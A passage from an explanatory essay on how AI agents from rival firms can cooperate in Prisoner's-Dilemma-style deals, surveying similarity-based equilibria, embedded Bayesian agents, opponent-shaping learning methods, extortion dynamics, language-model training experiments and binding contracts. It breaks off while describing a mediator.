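Two players who know that they reason alike can expect to make the same choice, so both cooperate. Rapoport made this argument in the 1960s, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised it in *Scientific American* in 1983 under the name *superrationality*.

Superrational players and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate for different reasons. ε-grounded FairBot rewards cooperation that it has observed in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) attributes superrational cooperation to a direct, non-causal link between the two players' choices, which requires no observation. Superrational cooperation also requires the players to face the same choice. *Superrational types* (2018) restricts its formal definition to symmetric games, because otherwise two players may value the results of the "same" action very differently.

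Philosophers have long disputed whether such a link is a good reason to cooperate. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken. If A's agent faces an exact copy of itself, learning that it had cooperated would imply a payoff of 2, and learning that it had defected would imply a payoff of 0, so it should cooperate. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. A's agent can't affect its copy's choice, and defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the copy does, so it should defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends the evidential answer for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting.

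### Judging from the principals' side

The two theories disagree about what an agent should do once it faces its copy, but the firms decide earlier, when they choose their agents. If B's agent responds to how similar A's agent is to it, changing A's agent changes what B's agent does, through ordinary cause and effect. Both theories take that effect into account, so a firm doesn't have to settle the dispute before choosing an agent.

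Oesterheld and four colleagues took this approach in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. They introduced *difference games*, which work as follows:

1. Each principal submits a *policy*, a rule that turns a number into an action or a random choice between actions.
2. A *difference function* compares the two policies and gives each agent a difference score, which may contain random error. Low scores mean that the policies are similar.
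3. Each agent applies its policy to its score, and the principals get the payoffs of the original game.

The function compares how the agents make this particular decision, including how they respond to difference scores. A mediator could calculate the score, so neither firm would have to show the other its code. A neural network can also learn much more easily from a single number than from another network, which may have just as many parameters.

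As in the program game, the firms can't replace their policies once the agents have their scores. The score also has to reflect the policies themselves. Suppose each firm instead chose a badge numbered from 1 to 100 and a rule for responding to the other agent's badge. A firm could give a defecting agent any badge, so both agents would defect in every equilibrium. A shared brand name has the same problem unless it reveals something about how the agents decide.

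### A threshold and a noisy score

In the simplest difference game, each firm chooses only a *threshold*. The firm's agent cooperates if its difference score is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. The score is the gap between the two firms' thresholds plus noise. Each agent's noise is a separate random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

Suppose both firms choose a threshold of 1. The gap is zero, so neither score can exceed 1. Both agents cooperate and each firm gets 2.

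Now suppose Firm A lowers its threshold by *x*, where *x* is at most one half. The gap becomes *x*, which has two effects:

- A's agent cooperates only if *x* plus its noise is at most 1 − *x*. This happens with probability 1 − 2*x*.
- B's agent cooperates only if *x* plus its noise is at most 1. This happens with probability 1 − *x*.

Firm A gains 3 when B's agent cooperates and loses 1 when its own does, so it earns on average:

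3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*

Lowering the threshold therefore costs Firm A money, even though its agent defects more often. Lowering it by more than ½ is worse still, because A's agent has already stopped cooperating at *x* = ½ and B's agent continues to cooperate less. Raising the threshold by *x* leaves Firm A with only 2 − 3*x*, because A's agent still always cooperates, but B's agent sees a larger difference and cooperates less. Neither firm gains by moving away from a threshold of 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

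Small mismatches do limited damage. If Firm A's supplier sets the threshold at 0.9 by mistake, A's agent cooperates 80% of the time and B's agent 90%, so Firm A earns 1.9 and Firm B earns 1.5. By contrast, two CliqueBots whose code differed by a single character would both defect and earn nothing.

Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives an equilibrium if both firms choose it. At 0.5, for instance, each agent cooperates half the time and each firm earns 1. There is also an equilibrium in which both firms set thresholds of 0 or less and their agents always defect.

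The shape of the noise matters more than its size. If the noise becomes ten times larger, the firms can multiply their thresholds by ten and get the same payoffs. But if the noise has no upper limit, some scores will exceed whatever threshold the firms choose, and full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. If the noise follows a bell curve and each record is worth 2 to the other firm instead of 3, a result by Oesterheld and his colleagues implies that each agent cooperates at most half the time in equilibrium.

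They also consider principals who can sometimes force a score down to zero. Suppose Firm B can do this with probability *m* to the score that A's agent sees, while its own agent still sees an honest score. If Firm B then lowers its threshold by *x*, it earns 2 − (1 − 3*m*)*x*, so it gains by cheating when *m* is above one third. An ordinary defector would have to get past a pass-or-fail check more than two thirds of the time to gain, but Firm B can defect partially by lowering its threshold only slightly. Even with *x* at one half, where Firm B's agent never cooperates, A's agent still cooperates half the time when the forgery fails.

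### Which deals a score can support

The threshold example relies on one particular difference function, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also contains a folk theorem about what other functions could achieve. The theorem covers any two-player game in which the principals can submit at least all *threshold policies*, which follow one strategy when the score is at or below some number and another when it is higher. Some difference function then supports a given outcome in equilibrium if and only if the outcome is individually rational. This remains true even if the function must be noiseless, give both agents the same score and use only the scores 0 and 1.

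The proof uses a function that gives a score of 0 when the principals submit the two intended policies and 1 when either principal submits something else. The policies respond to a 0 as Tennenholtz's programs respond to matching texts, and to a 1 as those programs respond to differing texts.

The theorem therefore allows functions that have little to do with similarity. For example, some function supports the lopsided deal in which A's agent always cooperates and B's cooperates only a third of the time. That function has to rate these two different policies as identical and two copies of A's policy as different.

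A second theorem rules out such functions. It assumes that the original game is a symmetric two-player game and that the agents use threshold policies. The table lists its other assumptions and shows why Oesterheld and his colleagues needed them.

| Assumption | Meaning | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable payoffs | Each player's payoff is the sum of a separate effect from each player's action | If cooperating agents also compete over a bonus that gives one of them 3 and the other 1, similarity gets them to cooperate but doesn't settle who gets the 3 |
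| Symmetry between policies | Swapping which principal submits which policy leaves the scores equally likely | The function can treat a generous policy and a stingier one as similar only when a particular principal submits the stingy one |
| Symmetry between observers | Both agents get equally good information | An agent that sometimes sees a false difference defects by mistake, and its principal earns more than the other |
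| Copies look most alike | For any cut-off, a policy is at least as likely to score below it against a copy as against any other policy | The function can support the lopsided deal |
| High scores are uninformative | Against any threshold policy, a principal can come as close as it likes to playing any strategy while drawing out the response to dissimilar agents as often as any policy could | A principal can threaten to punish agents that resemble its own, and so get its favourite outcome |

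Under these assumptions, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives both principals the same payoff. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here if no other equilibrium makes one principal better off without making the other worse off. Roughly, the payoffs are equal because a principal that earned less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. So if a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists, its payoffs are unique, and no other equilibrium gives either principal more.

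For the delivery firms, the best equilibrium has both agents cooperating equally often. This is an advantage over Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which allows many deals that the firms could disagree about. But the agents aren't guaranteed to cooperate all the time, and both firms can still ignore the scores and defect.

### Training networks to use the score

Oesterheld and his colleagues built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma to find out whether neural networks could learn such policies. Each agent chose a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function stood for cooperation and another for defection, and an agent cooperated more the closer its function was to the cooperative one. Each player received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. The difference score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise.

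In the first stage of training, each network learned separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The researchers called this "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random", or CCDR, after the behaviour it should produce. In the second stage, the two networks took turns adjusting to each other, with each update aimed only at raising that network's own payoff.

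| | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 28 | 26 |
| Runs that ended in partial cooperation | 26 | 0 |
| Average payoff over all runs | about −2.77 | about −5.26 |

The pretrained networks ended up a little closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, as we would expect from the uniqueness theorem. After the successful runs, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one run, none of these changes raised the network's payoff, which suggests that the networks had reached an equilibrium, at least against small changes.

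Without pretraining, neither network would have gained by starting to cooperate, because defecting is the best reply to a network that doesn't yet respond to similarity. Cooperating only with similar agents is the best reply when the other network follows the same policy. Pretraining gave both networks a rough version of that policy, and the second stage of training preserved part of it.

The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation in the second. Oesterheld and his colleagues also point out that a random network is a poor substitute for a trained defector. A network that has learned to tell copies from random networks may cooperate with agents that are too different from it, and defectors can then profit. In many other games, the best reply to a random opponent would do badly against a competent one.

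These networks had fewer than 9,000 parameters, and the researchers took the difference score as given instead of working out how to measure similarity between real agents. Later studies used language models, and giving them similarity scores changes how often many of them cooperate. Explaining why requires a theory of how the agent reasons, which difference games leave out.

### From Nash equilibrium to exact copies

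Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues proposed such a theory in August 2026, in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Suppose all players in a symmetric game follow the same strategy, and one of them considers switching to another. In a Nash equilibrium, that player assumes that the others will keep their strategy. Under the new theory, the player instead assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep their strategy. A strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if no player expects to gain from any switch under this assumption.

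If *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the players are exact copies, and they must choose the common strategy with the highest payoff. Intermediate values of *b* cover agents that are similar but not identical.

Suppose the delivery firms' agents are both set to defect, for a payoff of 0, and A's agent considers cooperating. B's agent follows with probability *b*, which gives Firm A 2, and otherwise defects, which gives it −1. The expected payoff is:

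2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1

This is above 0 when *b* is above one third. Now suppose both agents are set to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each, and A's agent considers defecting. B's agent also defects with probability *b*, which leaves Firm A with 0, and otherwise cooperates, which gives Firm A 3. Defecting is therefore worth 3(1 − *b*) on average, which is less than 2 when *b* is above one third. So mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium if the chance that the other agent deviates in the same way is above one third, and mutual defection is the only one if the chance is lower.

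The one-third threshold is the cost of giving up a record divided by the value of receiving one. If each record were worth 10 to the other firm, one chance in ten would be enough. Modest similarity can therefore support cooperation when the gains are much larger than the cost.

The change is more gradual in some other games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With the payoffs that Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues use, each driver goes straight 10% of the time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. This falls to about 3.3% when *b* is one half and to zero when the drivers are exact copies.

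There is also a proof that highly similar agents can't do much worse than exact copies. In a two-player game, a player in a similarity equilibrium gets at least what the best common strategy would give it, minus (1 − *b*) times the gap between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. If *b* is 0.95 and that gap is 4, as it is for the delivery firms, the loss is at most 0.2. The guarantee weakens with more players because it depends on the chance that everyone follows. With ten players and a *b* of 0.9 between each pair, that chance is about 39%.

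Some games have no similarity equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues give an example that resembles rock, paper, scissors. Two players who choose the same action get 1 each, but for each action there is another that earns 2 against it. A player who switches to it gets 2 with probability 1 − *b*, if the opponent stays, and 1 with probability *b*, if the opponent follows. The expected payoff is 2 − *b*, which is more than 1, so the players never settle on one action. Choosing at random doesn't produce an equilibrium either.

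### Whether the agent should reason this way

A similarity equilibrium brings back the dispute that difference games avoid, because a causal decision theorist who believes the agents' choices are merely correlated will defect at any value of *b*. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues accept this and offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models behave. They also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. That finding makes the description more useful, but it doesn't show that evidential reasoning is right.

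Another practical problem is that the model treats *b* as fixed, but Firm B can change its agent. Suppose the two agents would deviate alike 90% of the time, so A's agent cooperates. If Firm B then adds an instruction to defect and A's agent still believes that *b* is 0.9, Firm B gets 3. A difference game accounts for this, because the new instruction changes the policy and should raise the difference score. Evidential reasoning about similarity is safe for Firm A only if its agent's estimate of *b* also responds to such changes.

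### Inferring similarity without a score

An agent might also work out for itself how similar the other agent is. Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory of *embedded Bayesian agents*, which predict their own actions as well as everything else. Such an agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each containing both agents, and updates the probability of each as it learns more, including from its own decisions.

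For example, suppose A's agent considers two worlds equally likely. In one, both agents cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other, both cooperate 10% of the time. The agents choose independently in each world, so neither choice affects the other. But if A's agent decides to cooperate, it is probably in the first world:

1. The probability of the first world rises from 50% to 90%.
2. The predicted chance that B's agent cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
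3. If A's agent decides to defect instead, the same calculation gives 0.18.
4. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 × 0.82 − 1 = 1.46, and defecting is worth 3 × 0.18 = 0.54.

The agent cooperates without seeing any code or similarity score. In the firms' game, it cooperates whenever the two predictions differ by more than one third, the same threshold as before. Its reasoning depends on being unsure about itself. If it already knew which world it was in, it would learn nothing new from its choice, so both predictions would be the same and it would defect.

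Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium* as a set of strategies that are best for each agent given how similar the agents really are. They prove that if each agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one, then over many rounds its predictions become accurate and the agents approach a weaker *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each does best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, because it never sees their results.

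In the most general version of the theory, an agent starts by giving more weight to simpler worlds. A world is simpler to describe if two agents in it share part of a program, so the agent expects some similarity before it has any evidence. This makes cooperation easier to start, but the agent could lose a lot in a one-shot deal with a defector because it has no later round to use what it learned in.

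Agents built on language models may already reason somewhat like this. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that such agents consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The researchers attribute this to agents inferring that their partners behave like them. Earlier work surveyed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* found that some other learning methods lead agents to cooperate with an exact copy, while a standard form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, leads them to defect.

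## The case for learning to cooperate from experience

An agent can also learn from how the other agent behaves, without using code, simulations or similarity scores. Suppose the delivery firms swap records every week instead of once. If B's agent withholds its record whenever A's agent has just sent a useless one, A's agent can learn that sharing is in its interest without knowing how B's agent works. The two agents could have different suppliers, architectures and goals.

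Agents can learn this way only if they deal with each other repeatedly, and repetition already makes cooperation possible. Suppose both agents play tit for tat. If Firm A's agent defects once and then goes back to cooperating, the firm gains 1 that week and loses 3 the next. Neither firm gains by defecting as long as next week's payoffs count for at least a third as much as this week's, so mutual tit for tat is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the difficulty is getting two learners to reach the cooperative one. Nearly all the evidence on learned cooperation comes from repeated games, so it is only indirect evidence about a single deal.

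### Why independent learners end up defecting

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its parameters so that it more often takes the ones that earned more reward. The simplest way to train two agents is to let each treat the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this usually ends in mutual defection:

1. At first, both agents act almost at random. B's agent cooperates about equally often whether or not A's agent cooperated the week before.
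2. A's agent therefore earns 1 more each week by defecting, at no later cost, so it learns to defect. B's agent does the same.
3. Tit for tat would change these incentives, but neither agent has a reason to learn it, because rewarding a partner that doesn't respond to rewards only costs money.
4. Once both agents always defect, one that tries cooperating loses 1 and gets nothing back.

Reinforcement learning can lead language models into this trap too, even though they start out with cooperative habits from human text and later training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They removed the name of the game and relabelled the actions A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began with a higher payoff than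 mutual defection gives, and ordinary reinforcement learning drove every model's payoff down towards that level.

### Taking the other agent's learning into account

Independent learning does not account for how an agent's behaviour affects what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) includes this effect in the training rule. Its method, LOLA, is an early example of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent tries to influence the other's learning.

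An independent learner changes its parameters in the direction that raises its payoff against the other agent as it is now. A LOLA agent aims to raise its payoff against the other agent as it will be after its next learning step. For agents with one parameter each, *a* for A's agent and *b* for B's, the rule is:

change in *a* = δ [ ∂V_A/∂*a* + η (∂V_A/∂*b*)(∂²V_B/∂*a*∂*b*) ]

V_A and V_B are the firms' average payoffs, δ is the size of the learning steps that A's agent takes, and η is the size of the step it expects from B's agent. The first term in the brackets is independent learning. The second term multiplies Firm A's gain from a rise in *b* by how much a rise in *a* strengthens B's incentive to raise *b*. Suppose *b* is how often B's agent cooperates and *a* is how reliably A's agent repays cooperation. Firm A gains when B's agent cooperates more often, and more reliable repayment gives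 B's agent more reason to do so, so the second term pushes *a* up even when repaying cooperation brings no immediate gain.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and two independent learners −1.98. The LOLA agents played tit for tat 81% of the time, and the independent learners 20.8%. In a separate comparison, the researchers paired the two kinds of learner with each other. The table gives the row agent's average payoff.

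| | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A principal choosing between the two does better with LOLA whatever the other principal chooses. A more elaborate agent, which assumed its opponent used LOLA, got only −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so trying to exploit LOLA in this way brought no gain.

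LOLA doesn't entirely avoid inspection, because its learning rule requires the other agent's parameters. An agent can estimate them from the other's moves, but Foerster and colleagues found that this weakened cooperation. In the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with full access to the parameters and about 60% with estimates. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

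The rule also assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) introduced an alternative, SOS, which limits the shaping term when it would push learning in the wrong direction.

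*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) compares LOLA and SOS in the "tandem game". Each player picks a number and gains from making it larger, but both lose if the sum is far from zero. When two LOLA agents play, each raises its number, expecting the other to lower its own, and both earn less than two SOS agents would. But a LOLA agent exploits an SOS agent, so LOLA is the better choice against either, and principals choosing a learning method for their agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

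### Learning in a one-shot program game

Hutter's main experiments are unusual because the underlying game is one-shot and the agents can predict each other. Each agent has four adjustable probabilities:

- how often it predicts the other agent's move before acting
- how often it cooperates when it makes no prediction
- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation
- how often it cooperates after predicting defection

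ε-grounded FairBot, which almost always copies what it predicts and otherwise cooperates, is one setting of these probabilities. Hutter required each agent to act without a prediction at least once in 1,000 times, so that the chain of predictions would end. The agents played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, updated their probabilities and played again, for 1,000 updates in each of 100 runs. Mutual cooperation paid 30 and mutual defection 10.

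Independent learners learned to defect, although cooperative programs were available to them. They did so even when Hutter started them close to ε-grounded FairBot, where cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates. This happened because a near-copy of FairBot sometimes defects by accident, and an agent that copies the defection sets off further retaliation. An agent that cooperates regardless avoids this and earns slightly more. Both agents therefore learn to predict less and forgive more, until neither has much reason to cooperate. The networks in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* failed in a similar way without pretraining.

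With LOLA or SOS, the agents learned to cooperate from random starting points. In one set of LOLA runs, the agent that did better averaged 29.19 at the end and the other 28.74. Cooperation was most reliable when each agent expected the other to take learning steps about three times as large as it really took. An agent gained no advantage by expecting larger steps than its opponent expected, so principals had no reason to keep raising the expected step size to outdo each other.

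The same methods helped little in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Two independent learners settled into one driver always going straight and the other always swerving, for an average payoff of 20. Hutter found that a shaping agent could often force its opponent to swerve, but when both principals submitted the most successful version, they again averaged about 20. With a cruder approximation of the shaping rule and large expected steps, each driver expected the other to swerve, so both went straight, which is the worst outcome for both.

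These experiments are as much evidence for inspection as for learning. The agents could predict each other's moves and anticipate each other's updates, and they needed both abilities to cooperate in a one-shot game.

### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA's success was puzzling, because one might expect two agents that try to manipulate each other to end up in conflict. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) traced that success to *extortion*, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation the other player's best reply but keeps most of the gain.

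Suppose Firm A's agent cooperates half the time after Firm B's agent cooperates, and never after Firm B's agent defects. Each time Firm B's agent cooperates, Firm B loses 1 but gains 1.5 on average the following week. If Firm B cares enough about the following week, its agent does best by cooperating every time. Firm B then earns an average of 0.5 a week, and Firm A earns 2.5.

Now suppose both agents follow this rule. Each repays cooperation only half the time, so cooperation soon stops and both firms earn almost nothing. But each agent gives the other a reason to cooperate more, because cooperating costs 1 and brings back 1.5. As both learn to repay cooperation more reliably, each firm's earnings approach the 2 a week that mutual cooperation yields.

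Meulemans and colleagues found this pattern in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A learning-aware agent, which takes into account how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns, extorted an independent learner even if it started out always defecting. When the researchers then trained two extorters against each other, both learned to cooperate.

Cooperation also emerged when learning-aware agents trained in a group that included independent learners, whereas a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. In the mixed group, independent learners visibly change their behaviour in response to rewards, which teaches a learning-aware agent that it can escape defection by influencing its partner. Other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which teaches the agent to offer better terms.

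This also explains how LOLA behaves. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. If it looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner can be influenced but still behaves much like the real opponent. Meulemans and colleagues found that when LOLA agents looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both received low payoffs. Their payoffs improved when a term was added for learning against the opponent's current policy.

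Their own training method, COALA-PG, doesn't need the other agent's parameters. The learning-aware agent sees a long record of many games, with its partner learning between games, and must work out from it what kind of partner it has. After training in a mixed group, these agents cooperated with each other and extorted independent learners. But the method still divides the agents into those that learn quickly and those that watch them learn.

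### Training against varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents are recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier moves from one round to the next. Such a network can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its parameters, which training updates between games. The same agent can therefore be a fast learner within a game and a slow, learning-aware one across many games.

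Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed random strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was not told which type of opponent it had. Across ten runs with different random seeds, agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other.

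To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed random strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the adaptive agent responded to pressure by cooperating more.
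3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then made the more cooperative behaviour permanent.

In the full experiment, these pressures act at once. The random strategies keep the agents adaptive, which lets each agent influence the other.

Two changes to the training led to mutual defection. In one, the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so the agents had no need to learn how to adapt. In the other, they told each agent at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. This led to defection because an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't have to learn from the opponent's moves, so the opponent can't use those moves to influence it. In methods based on inspection, by contrast, cooperation usually depends on better information about the other agent.

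The results held for two training methods, a standard algorithm called A2C and a new one called Predictive Policy Improvement. A2C was less stable when Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. The agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. The researchers tested only the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with small networks and fixed strategies that remembered a single round.

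Weis and colleagues suggest that language models are well suited to learning cooperation this way, since they already adapt to what they read and have trained on varied behaviour. Experiments by Piche and colleagues show that this background isn't enough by itself. Their models became greedy when they trained against current copies of themselves, and adding earlier copies as opponents didn't change the result. Old versions of one agent may be too similar to provide the variety that random strategies do.

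### Agents that predict themselves

Shaping methods usually assume that the other agent isn't trying to shape them. If it is, each agent has to predict the other's predictions, which leads to the same endless regress as with two CopyBots. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by predicting themselves and the other agents with a single model. They learn from a predicted future in which the other agents have changed, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning repeats what worked in the past.

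The theory requires each agent's list of possible worlds to include the real one. This is hard to ensure when the real world contains other, equally complicated agents that are also predicting the first agent. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets idealised agents reason about other agents with access to the same device. No ordinary computer program can fully implement one.

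Predictive Policy Improvement is a practical approximation. The agent trains a network to predict rewards and moves, including its own. Before acting, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the action with the better predicted results. Acting on these predictions changes the data that the network trains on. Weis and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this loop has a stable point, where no small change to any network would improve its predictions. The proof doesn't guarantee cooperation, because agents that always defect can also predict each other accurately.

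### Language models and other games

Piche and colleagues got language models to cooperate by adding a term to the training rule, a method they call Advantage Alignment. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the term strengthens actions that help the other agent, and if it has done worse, the term strengthens actions that hurt the other agent. This teaches reciprocity without requiring the agent to calculate how the other's parameters will change.

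They tried it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games. In the more complicated bargaining game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages about their hands and then claim coins at the same time. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all. The table gives average payoffs per round.

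| Pair of agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative and always cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Always cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from full cooperation for protection against greedy agents. Training is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires information about how well each action worked out for the other agent. A rival firm might not provide this information, though the agent no longer needs it once trained.

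Shaping can help both sides when their interests are closer. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2, to play this game repeatedly. Two independent learners averaged 1.30 each and usually settled on hare. When one of them was a shaper, both hunted stag and averaged 3.96. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner. The main experiments tested shapers only against independent learners, so they don't show how two shapers would affect each other.

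Agents have also learned to cooperate in a game with longer sequences of actions. In CleanUp-lite, two agents pick apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Each would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and either can temporarily freeze the other with a "zap". Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found that agents trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods.

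### Partners from separate training runs

The delivery firms' agents would come from different suppliers and might never have met. Two agents can do badly together even if each has learned a sensible strategy. Suppose both play tit for tat, but A's agent opens by cooperating and B's opens by defecting. They will take turns exploiting each other forever, and each firm will average 1 a week instead of 2. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that strategies from different equilibria of a repeated game typically don't cooperate with each other.

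The best available evidence comes from Piche and colleagues, who froze agents trained with Advantage Alignment and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, taught an agent to exploit it. A frozen agent can therefore teach a new agent to cooperate, but the new agent needs many practice games with that partner. The learning algorithms in Foerster and colleagues' tournament also adapted to each other over 1,000 games, and LOLA earned the highest average payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

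A stricter test would train several cooperative agents separately, stop their learning and then have them meet for the first time. None of the studies described here includes such a test among its main experiments. Piche and colleagues' figure for two Advantage Alignment agents, for example, comes from each agent playing itself. The studies also do not test whether agents with different architectures would cooperate on first meeting, the case that matters most for firms with different suppliers.

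In one such test, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run. This shows that separately trained agents can develop compatible habits, but because drivers share an interest in avoiding collisions, it doesn't show that such agents can resist a temptation to cheat. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) states that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". It cites two existing tests of agents whose interests partly conflict: Melting Pot, a collection of games that includes the original version of CleanUp, and the Concordia Contest for language-model agents. It argues for using such settings in training as well.

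Even an agent that passed these tests would have trouble with a one-shot deal. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an Advantage Alignment agent cooperates in the first round and defects afterwards if the other agent defected. It loses the first round to a defector, and that loss is small only when many rounds follow.

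## The case for contracts, mediators and reputation instead

Each method so far depends on how an agent decides whether to cooperate. Companies that deal with strangers usually rely on contracts, intermediaries and references. These change what a selfish agent gains by defecting, so they can work between agents with different code and goals. Outsiders can also inspect a contract or a public record more easily than a neural network.

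### A fine for defecting

Suppose the delivery firms sign a contract under which a firm whose agent sends a useless record pays the other firm 1.5. If both agents defect, the payments cancel. The payoffs become:

| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A's agent defects** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Any fine above 1 has this effect, because defecting saves a firm only 1. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same fine in its own Prisoner's Dilemma. Either firm can refuse to sign, but both have reason to accept, because without the contract both agents defect and both firms get 0. The contract still works if Firm B replaces its agent after signing, since any agent that wants a higher payoff will cooperate.

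Payments can also help when cooperation alone would leave someone worse off. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' simulations, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge. The ambulance loses 100 for each moment of delay, while a car loses only 1. Giving way leaves the cars worse off, but the ambulance can pay them to do it.

The payments have to be binding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with contracts learned to cooperate fully in groups of two, four and eight. Agents that could only give each other voluntary gifts ended up defecting, because a gift the giver can withhold doesn't change the equilibria.

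Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that if one agent proposes the contract and can choose from a wide enough range, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group its highest total payoff. But the proposer keeps all the gain. Firm A could add a signing fee of 2, which would leave it with 4 and Firm B with 0, no better than Firm B would do without a deal. The result can fail if several agents may propose contracts, so sharing the gain fairly is a separate bargaining problem.

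### A mediator that acts for both firms

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study a mediator that acts for any player who delegates to it. Players can still act for themselves. For the delivery firms, the mediator could publish this rule:

1. If both firms delegate, it sends both full records.
2. If only one firm delegates, it sends that firm's useless old record.

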